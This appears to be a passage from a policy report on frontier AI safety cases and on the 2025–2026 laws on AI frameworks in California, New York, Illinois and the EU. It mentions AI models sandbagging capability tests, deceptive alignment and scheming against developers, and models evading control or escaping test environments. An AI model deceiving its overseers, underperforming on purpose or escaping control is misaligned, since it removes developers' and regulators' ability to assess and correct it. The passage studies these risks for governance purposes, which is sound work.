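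| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause one but reliably will not | Good behaviour in tests may not continue in use |
| Deference | Cannot get at the diamond, according to the head of the security firm | Is safe, according to a credible AI adviser | The adviser must itself be trustworthy |

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. Tests of dangerous abilities are practical and can give strong evidence, but an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. None of the 16 arguments they rated got top marks for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

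To build a complete safety case, the developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights. Next it divides the system into smaller parts and assesses what each could do alone, then what they could do together. The last step matters when thousands of copies of a model work at once, because together they may be able to do things that no single copy can.

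Clymer and colleagues also wanted independent experts to write a risk case against the system, so that a regulator would hear both sides before deciding.

### From a cyber claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk and divides that claim into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but develops only the cyber part. It uses no numerical risk criterion, because Goemans, Buhl and colleagues thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI.

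They separate conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.

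Testing this on a real water company would be dangerous, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. In these exercises, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The table follows the argument from the kinds of attack down to the test.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
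|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | They pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may come too fast, and the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model |
| Risk models | The developer has chosen the right ones | Review by outside experts | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them cannot help with the real attack | Expert opinion and experiments with people at each skill level | Testers may choose tasks that the model does badly |
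| Test result | The model scores below the apprentice level | Scores and an independent review | Testers may have made mistakes in running or reading the test |
| Effort | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the tests, and results after fine-tuning | Attackers may have better techniques or training data |

The effort claim covers two problems. Testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful hacking can help with both, but it may still fail to reveal a hidden ability.

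Suppose that apprentices with internet access solve 12 of 40 tasks on average, while non-experts solve four alone and seven with the model's help. Seven is below 12, so the claim passes this test. But suppose the model succeeds at one of the harder tasks only once in 10 attempts, and the testers give it a single attempt. An attacker who can run it 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, chance of at least one success. The score means little unless the test allows as many attempts as a real attacker would make.

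The template also measures an attacker's skill but not the number of attacks. If a model let an apprentice attack 1,000 targets instead of 10, the apprentice would cause far more harm without reaching a higher skill level. Goemans and colleagues list this as a topic for further research.

Less than two years later, the template no longer suited the strongest models. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so it could not have argued that the model was harmless because it lacked dangerous capabilities. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will behave well. In 2024 both Buhl and Clymer thought the evidence for such arguments needed much more research.

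### What critical-systems engineers ask

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked for decades on the assurance of systems such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby put four questions to AI developers:

- What is the system?
- How good does it have to be?
- How does the seriousness of a failure affect the way engineers develop it?
- How much should we trust it?

Developers often answer the first question too narrowly, by considering only the model. The system also includes its users, the company's staff and the way updates reach customers. The second question involves a political choice about who bears the risk and who benefits. On the third, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that extreme risks may call for failure rates of around one in a billion per hour, and that developers cannot reach them by applying everyday methods a little more carefully.

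Aviation suggests that the greatest difficulty may lie in writing safety requirements that deal with all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that happened because its software failed to meet its specification. The failures came from incomplete safety requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Testing whether a product meets its requirements does not show whether those requirements are the right ones.

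A general-purpose model learns its behaviour, so nobody can check it against a detailed specification. Its developer also cannot list all the hazards, because people use the model in so many settings. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend studying representative applications in detail and working out which general claims about a model would most help the companies that build it into products.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) had already addressed trust by proposing that each step of an argument should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. It also considers how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its opposite.

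A model's failure on a set of hacking tasks is much better evidence that it is harmless if the testing was thorough. Suppose that, before the test, an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model could help an attacker. A harmless model would fail the tasks 95 per cent of the time. If the testers made little effort, a dangerous one might fail half the time. Failure would then be only 1.9 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one (0.95 ÷ 0.5), and the assessor's belief that the model is harmless should rise from 50 to about 66 per cent. If more thorough testing cut a dangerous model's chance of failing to 5 per cent, the ratio would be 19, and the belief should rise to 95 per cent.

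Bloomfield and Rushby set a further condition, that nobody can think of credible new information that would overturn the conclusion. This is hard to meet for frontier AI, because a prompting technique discovered next month may reveal a new ability. Clymer and colleagues partly address this problem with a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, a modest improvement in technique is unlikely to make it dangerous.

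An assessor looks for such information by raising defeaters, which are doubts about the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping a record of refuted defeaters so that a later assessor with the same doubt can find the answer. An assessor can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. The cyber template is unfinished by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard because it lists doubts, such as the developer's reluctance to withdraw a model, but does not resolve them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a full case would have to explain how the developer deals with each doubt.

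### The objections from York

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York objected that researchers had borrowed the safety case but left out much of the method behind it. Their main complaint was about timing. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on whether to deploy a finished system, and say only that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. In aviation, by contrast, engineers run tests, such as how a propeller copes with bird strikes, but passing them is not what makes an aircraft safe. Its safety comes from decisions the engineers made throughout its development.

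AI developers also make important decisions long before release. For example, they decide whether to filter information about weapons out of the training data, and whether to adopt a new architecture that performs better but hides the model's reasoning, which would make bad intentions harder to detect. Both decisions are hard to change by the time a model is tested just before release.

The York researchers also found that the cyber template's claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument for why those measures are enough.

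They also thought the hazard analysis was thin. Safety engineers treat any potential source of harm as a hazard and then estimate the risk, whereas the AI proposals mostly start from catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues consider a model that has learned the wrong goal. If this fault counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, a developer might ignore it in the minor incidents that come first.

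Clymer and Buhl both justified safety cases by pointing to their use in older industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI companies adopt the name without the methods. Even with the methods, the benefit is uncertain, because there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

### The worked case on deception and weapons

Feakins and colleagues drew a small safety case in Goal Structuring Notation to show what they would do instead. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events could defeat this goal. One is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims during training but later pursues different ones.

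For each event, the argument has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment. Each branch needs its own evidence, so a developer could not complete the argument by testing only the finished model. The diagram also marks where a claim needs a further argument about how confident the developer is in it.

The case relies on a risk assessment. For weapons, the steps might be:

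1. The developer traces the dangerous ability to information in the training data. It cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data.
2. It trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This method is imperfect.
3. It adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

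Feakins and colleagues also use deliberative alignment as an example for deception. They cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. In that research, the method cut scheming (pursuing hidden aims against the developer's wishes) in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

The worked case corrects the timing and makes someone responsible for the residual risk. It is less convincing on how much risk remains. In the weapons example, the owner accepts the risk that human feedback makes the model more inclined to flatter its users. That side effect is real, but dangerous answers that still get through are a greater worry, and the example does not estimate how many there would be. A scheming rate of 1 per cent would also mean 10,000 cases in a million comparable tasks. The evidence comes from published studies of various models, so a developer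 would have to replace it with results for its own model.

Feakins and colleagues suggest applying the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule to risks as severe as human extinction, where even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. But if the harm counts as infinite, no safeguard could cost too much, so the developer could never stop adding more. The rule helps only after somebody has put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

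### Which objections hold for a general-purpose model

Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model, but the developer knows how it trains the model, so the objection about timing still holds. Harm can also occur before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Goemans and colleagues could answer that a model's history does not matter if the model is incapable of harm. This is a good reply for a weak model that nobody can modify much. It is less persuasive for a strong model, whose abilities may grow with fine-tuning or better software, and it fails once the model can cause harm.

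Buhl and colleagues have a better answer, because they had already described a safety case that covers a model's whole life. The developer sketches the argument during development and uses it to choose safeguards and find gaps. After release, the developer measures whether the safeguards work as well as predicted and updates the case if, for example, someone finds a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues mention this account but call it brief. That is a fair criticism of emphasis, since the account takes up only a short part of a paper that mainly discusses deployment.

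The objection about missing arguments is weak if it concerns only notation. The argument element is optional in Claims, Arguments and Evidence, and Goemans and colleagues explain in prose why they chose monitoring for attacks that nobody can foresee. But their reasoning has a gap, which becomes clear when the steps must be deductive, as Bloomfield and Rushby demand. Monitoring prevents harm only if the developer can detect a new kind of attack and stop it before it does serious damage. The template lists this condition as a doubt, but the argument needs it as a claim supported by its own evidence. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that claim would usually be false, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

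The lack of a fixed use limits how thoroughly anyone can analyse hazards. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should include, and their worked case covers only two. Prioritising catastrophes is defensible if the developer says what it has left out. The developer could also examine a few common uses in depth, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, and leave the rest to the companies that know their own settings.

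In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The company knows its factory floor but cannot examine how the model was trained. It would benefit from a component safety case, in which the model's developer argues for general claims that customers can use in their own safety cases. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently provide such safety cases.

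Feakins and colleagues also criticised Clymer's suggestion that regulators turn parts of safety cases into hard standards, arguing that a safety case should change with the system. This criticism is too strong, because Clymer and colleagues wanted hard standards only where appropriate, each explicitly linked to the argument behind it. Aviation already combines fixed requirements with broader judgement. A rule to secure a model's weights, for example, can stay the same for years while the argument about the model's abilities changes.

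### Safety cases for real models

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that a model was unable to scheme successfully. The evidence included tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

Outsiders could then examine the argument, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how one team did so using Bloomfield and Rushby's method. Team members first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, built a model of the system it covered, weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims. This team tested the argument itself, whereas TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo had covered how the company managed its safety case.

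Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for their imaginary robot maker and concluded that the case's inability argument arguably also relied on human oversight. If so, a customer that gave the agent less oversight could not rely on the same conclusion. Publishing a safety case allows others to find hidden assumptions like this one.

DeepMind's case and the similar section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report deal with the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. A full safety case would also have to cover misuse and show that the combined risks are acceptable.

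### The sceptics

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that companies would mostly write bad safety cases. Like Leveson, he worries about confirmation bias in the people who write them. The company would want the document to make it look good, and would very likely go ahead even if nobody could write a convincing safety case.

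He prefers a risk report, which gathers the evidence for and against danger without having to reach a conclusion. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks the company cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report, comment on anything the company removed from the public version and ask for more information.

Greenblatt also gives the main counterargument, which again concerns the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a safety case would fail, but a risk report may find no compelling proof of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would make anyone stop them.

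That doubt is justified while safety cases are voluntary, because a careless company can ignore the weaknesses in its own argument and a careful one might have stopped anyway. It applies less to the nuclear and offshore industries, where an operator may not start until a regulator accepts its safety case. Safety cases and risk reports can also be combined, and Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

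Feakins and colleagues think his complaint describes what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", and reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Buhl and colleagues, who are more cautious, want developers to start writing safety cases now because the method can only improve through practice, but advise decision-makers not to rely on the cases until the method is more robust.

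AI has since made paper safety easier to produce. Barrett and colleagues warn that a model can generate a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands, and that executives under pressure to release may have little time to check it. They want the executive who approves a release to sign a statement saying which parts of the case he or she understands, takes on trust or does not understand. Tests would support the statement, and might require the executive to defend the case without AI help, predict what would follow if a piece of evidence proved wrong, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by a model.

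Barrett and colleagues devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone. The tests would take up an executive's time just before a release, when companies are least willing to spare it. Someone who had only read the summary would also find them difficult to pass.

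## Laws on frontier AI frameworks, 2025–2026

California was the first American state to require AI developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much the same wording. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which relies more on officials reading companies' documents and less on making them public.

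### Who has to comply with SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets developers' duties according to training compute and revenue. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Only large frontier developers need a framework. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would just have to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses.

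The framework must address catastrophic risk. Besides the severity threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, the definition requires that the harm arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Thousands of separate small frauds by a model would therefore fall outside the definition, however large the total loss.

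The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the only other source is an AI model. This settles part of the dispute over baselines, because a developer can discount a danger if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not merely because a rival's model also gives them. Anthropic's policy leaves more room to discount a danger because of rivals' models, provided its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

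### What a large developer must do

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. SB 53 also requires a large developer to:

- publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved;
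- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The company must also follow its framework. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked mainly its reputation. Each violation can now bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can sue for. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

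SB 53 allows a company to rewrite its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a literal reading, a company could relax a rule, release a model and announce the change four weeks later. Anthropic goes further than the law by promising to publish each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect.

Companies can also split their promises between a voluntary document and a separate one for regulators, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary document could argue that California cannot enforce that document. The Attorney General would still have a case under the ban on misleading statements if the company had falsely claimed to be keeping the promise.

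Federal rules can replace only SB 53's incident-reporting requirements, not its requirements for the framework or the model reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least equivalent to California's, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that rule instead. Breaking the federal rule would then count as breaking Californian law.

### How developers answer the clause on standards

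The clause on standards only requires a company to describe its approach, and the company chooses the standards. Three published documents show how much these descriptions can vary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its approach as "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It also draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. A claim to be informed by a standard is as hard to audit as Waymo's 2020 statement that it had learned from ISO 26262.

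Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and cyberattacks. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and its main outside reference, RAND's security levels, concerns model theft rather than risk management as a whole.

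The third document is a template from METR (2025) that any developer may copy. METR based an earlier version on a draft of the European Code of Practice. The template's headings for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them closely follow the sequence in ISO 31000. A company that filled in the template would be using the structure of a risk-management standard, perhaps without citing one.

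A reader could learn from these documents which outside sources a company prefers, but could not tell from a management standard, a security scale and a set of headings whether one company accepts more risk than another.

### Could a company report doing almost nothing?

The main objection to SB 53 is that it requires companies to describe how they use international standards but does not require them to use any. A company that had considered the standards and decided to use none could say so without breaching the clause. The clause on outside assessors also requires only a description.

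By definition, a framework must consist of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement of good intentions would probably not meet this minimum, but a set of weak protocols might.

The duty to comply may even discourage ambitious promises. If the town in the delivery robot example had a law like SB 53, it could fine a company that promised at most two serious injuries per million deliveries and caused three, but not a rival that promised at most 200 and caused 150. A company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend the higher limit.

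One reply, suggested by the legislature's findings, is that officials have to see what companies do and what goes wrong before they can decide which practices to require. The legislature found that the major developers already publish frameworks, but that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. It also presented transparency as a way to build up evidence and recognise good practice, and anticipated that further legislation may be needed. Buhl and colleagues similarly expected regulators to turn safety case methods into precise rules as those methods matured.

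This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but SB 53 limits the evidence that disclosure can provide. The findings call for "standardized" reporting, yet the law sets no common risk measure or test method, so two companies' results may not be comparable. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will see only anonymous, combined information about them.

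The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of it covers cases in which somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The rest covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in at another company in which nobody is hurt, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, might not qualify. Such near misses are useful evidence for anyone writing later rules because they are more common than catastrophes.

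CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in its comparison *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise what leading developers already did. The law therefore probably demanded little new from Anthropic, but it made it harder for any large developer to stop publishing its safety framework.

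### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects for a framework. One difference is that a large developer in California describes how it "approaches" these subjects, while one in New York "describes in detail how" it "handles" them. A New York official could therefore more easily reject a vague answer about standards, although a company may still say it uses none.

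New York is stricter in several other ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it happened or learn enough to believe so reasonably.
- A company that wants to send its summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than every three months needs the state's agreement.
- Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts every two years, and share the cost of the office that enforces the law.
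- The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could use this power to ask for more comparable information without a new law. As in California, a designated federal rule can replace only the duty to report incidents, but New York still requires a copy of every report.

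According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of the RAISE Act has lower fines than the original proposal and omits outside audits and whistleblower protections.

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits start in 2028. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and that they assess internal controls and whether the company substantially complies with the Act.

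An Illinois auditor could discover that a company had ignored its framework, something readers cannot learn from the published framework alone. But the audit, like TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, may not test whether the company's limits are strict enough.

### The European duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The provider must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

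The European Commission's list of risks is broader than California's. It includes weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A framework written only for SB 53 would therefore be incomplete in Europe.

The Act does not specify how providers should carry out these duties. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to producing two documents.

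One is a safety and security framework, which covers all of the company's most capable models. In it, the company defines levels of risk, states which it will accept, estimates when its models will reach the next level, and explains its safeguards and who is responsible for them. It resembles an ordinary frontier AI framework but adds an explicit decision on whether each risk is acceptable, the step that Ziosi and colleagues often found missing.

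The other document is a model report, which the company gives to the Commission's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The report has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This nearly amounts to requiring a safety case with its defeaters. The AI Office receives both documents, while the public may see only summaries. Officials can therefore examine information that a company would remove from a public document, but outside researchers have less to check than if the full reports were public.

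Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This gives companies a reason to adopt a common format without forcing them to.

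### What a harmonised standard would add

A presumption of conformity requires a harmonised standard on the duties for systemic risk, cited in the EU's Official Journal. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. The Act treats the Code as a temporary substitute until such a standard exists.

No harmonised standard yet covers the safety of the most capable AI models, because the European standards committee is working on high-risk systems. OpenAI therefore cannot use EN 18286 to gain a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act for the safety of such models, although the maker of a hiring system can use it to gain one for quality management.

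A poor standard could be worse than the Code. If it listed tests that soon became obsolete, a company could run them and claim the presumption of conformity even if its newest model had dangerous abilities that the tests did not measure.

### The European position in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training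 data.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. The robot maker that Barrett and colleagues imagined could do so if an AI developer refused to supply the documentation the Act requires, but not if it refused to supply a component safety case, because the Act does not require one.

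Legislators agreed in July to delay other parts of the Act, but they gave frontier developers no extension. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

It is unsettled whether the Act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that it does, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's article on these models requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not expressly say that outsiders must carry them out. The Code explicitly calls for independent evaluators but allows exceptions. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

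It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under this reading, the Commission could act only after an escape, months after the decisions that might have prevented it. SB 53 is clearer because it requires a developer to assess the risks of internal use whether or not anything has gone wrong.

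In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations in December or January. The Commission had imposed no penalty by early December.

European fines can be far higher than American ones. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For three violations by a company with a turnover of $20 billion, California could seek up to $3 million and New York up to $7 million ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the others), while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. The comparison is rough because neither American law defines how to count violations when a company neglects a safeguard for months. California can penalise a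 company just for breaking its own framework, whereas the Commission has to establish a breach of the AI Act.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that did so.

The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on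 a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

The Senate had rejected the simplest form of pre-emption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes what large developers would have had to do in return:

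- publish a frontier AI framework;
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems;
- pay up to $1 million per violation per day if they failed to comply.

Under the draft, a violation that lasted 90 days could have cost $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted it as a single violation. The draft would therefore have replaced the state laws with stricter federal rules, but the audits and the main limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

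The draft was then split into separate bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, would require incident reports, plans for severe risks, and reviews by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

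On 19 November Trahan's office outlined a different approach, "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The full text had not been published ten days later. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats had by then won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January, so a bill that only removes state protections has little chance in the House.

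Supporters of pre-emption want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would be especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches, and that three years is "a lifetime in AI". He still thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

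The complaint that state laws are inconsistent applies less to frontier models than to AI in general. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, so small businesses are exempt from the main duties in all three. A large developer can meet the different reporting deadlines by following the shortest one everywhere. Audits could cause more trouble if several states required separate ones, because staff would have to explain the same safeguards to each auditor.

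Developers accept a national standard but disagree about its terms. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomes what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws gradually produce a national standard. Anthropic opposes federal pre-emption of state laws unless Congress enacts a rigorous federal regime for catastrophic risks, and even then would limit pre-emption to the specific functions the regime covers.

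A federal floor would preserve state rules that are more protective than the federal ones, but somebody would have to decide which rules qualify. If one state required a yearly audit with a published report and federal law required a confidential audit every six months, supporters of either could argue that it was more protective. Courts would probably have to settle such cases one at a time, unless Congress named an agency to do it.

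### The three laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Covered developers | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
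| Required document | Public framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Records of evaluations and risk measures; under the Code, a framework and a model report for the AI Office |
| Role of standards | Company describes how it approaches them | Company describes in detail how it handles them | A harmonised standard would give a presumption of conformity, but none yet covers these duties |
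| Outside review | Not compulsory; company discloses how far it used outsiders | Not compulsory; same disclosure | Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office may evaluate a model itself |
| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater; restrictions on the model |

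## Safety cases in vehicle law, 2024–2026

Frontier AI laws mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk, whereas vehicle law has begun to require manufacturers to argue that their products are safe. In many countries, an official will have to examine that argument before the vehicle goes on sale. The main texts are the rules on automated driving that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted on 24 June 2026. They cover vehicles that can do all the driving within a defined operational design domain, including Level 3 vehicles, which need a person who can take over when prompted, and Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, which don't.

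### Two treaties

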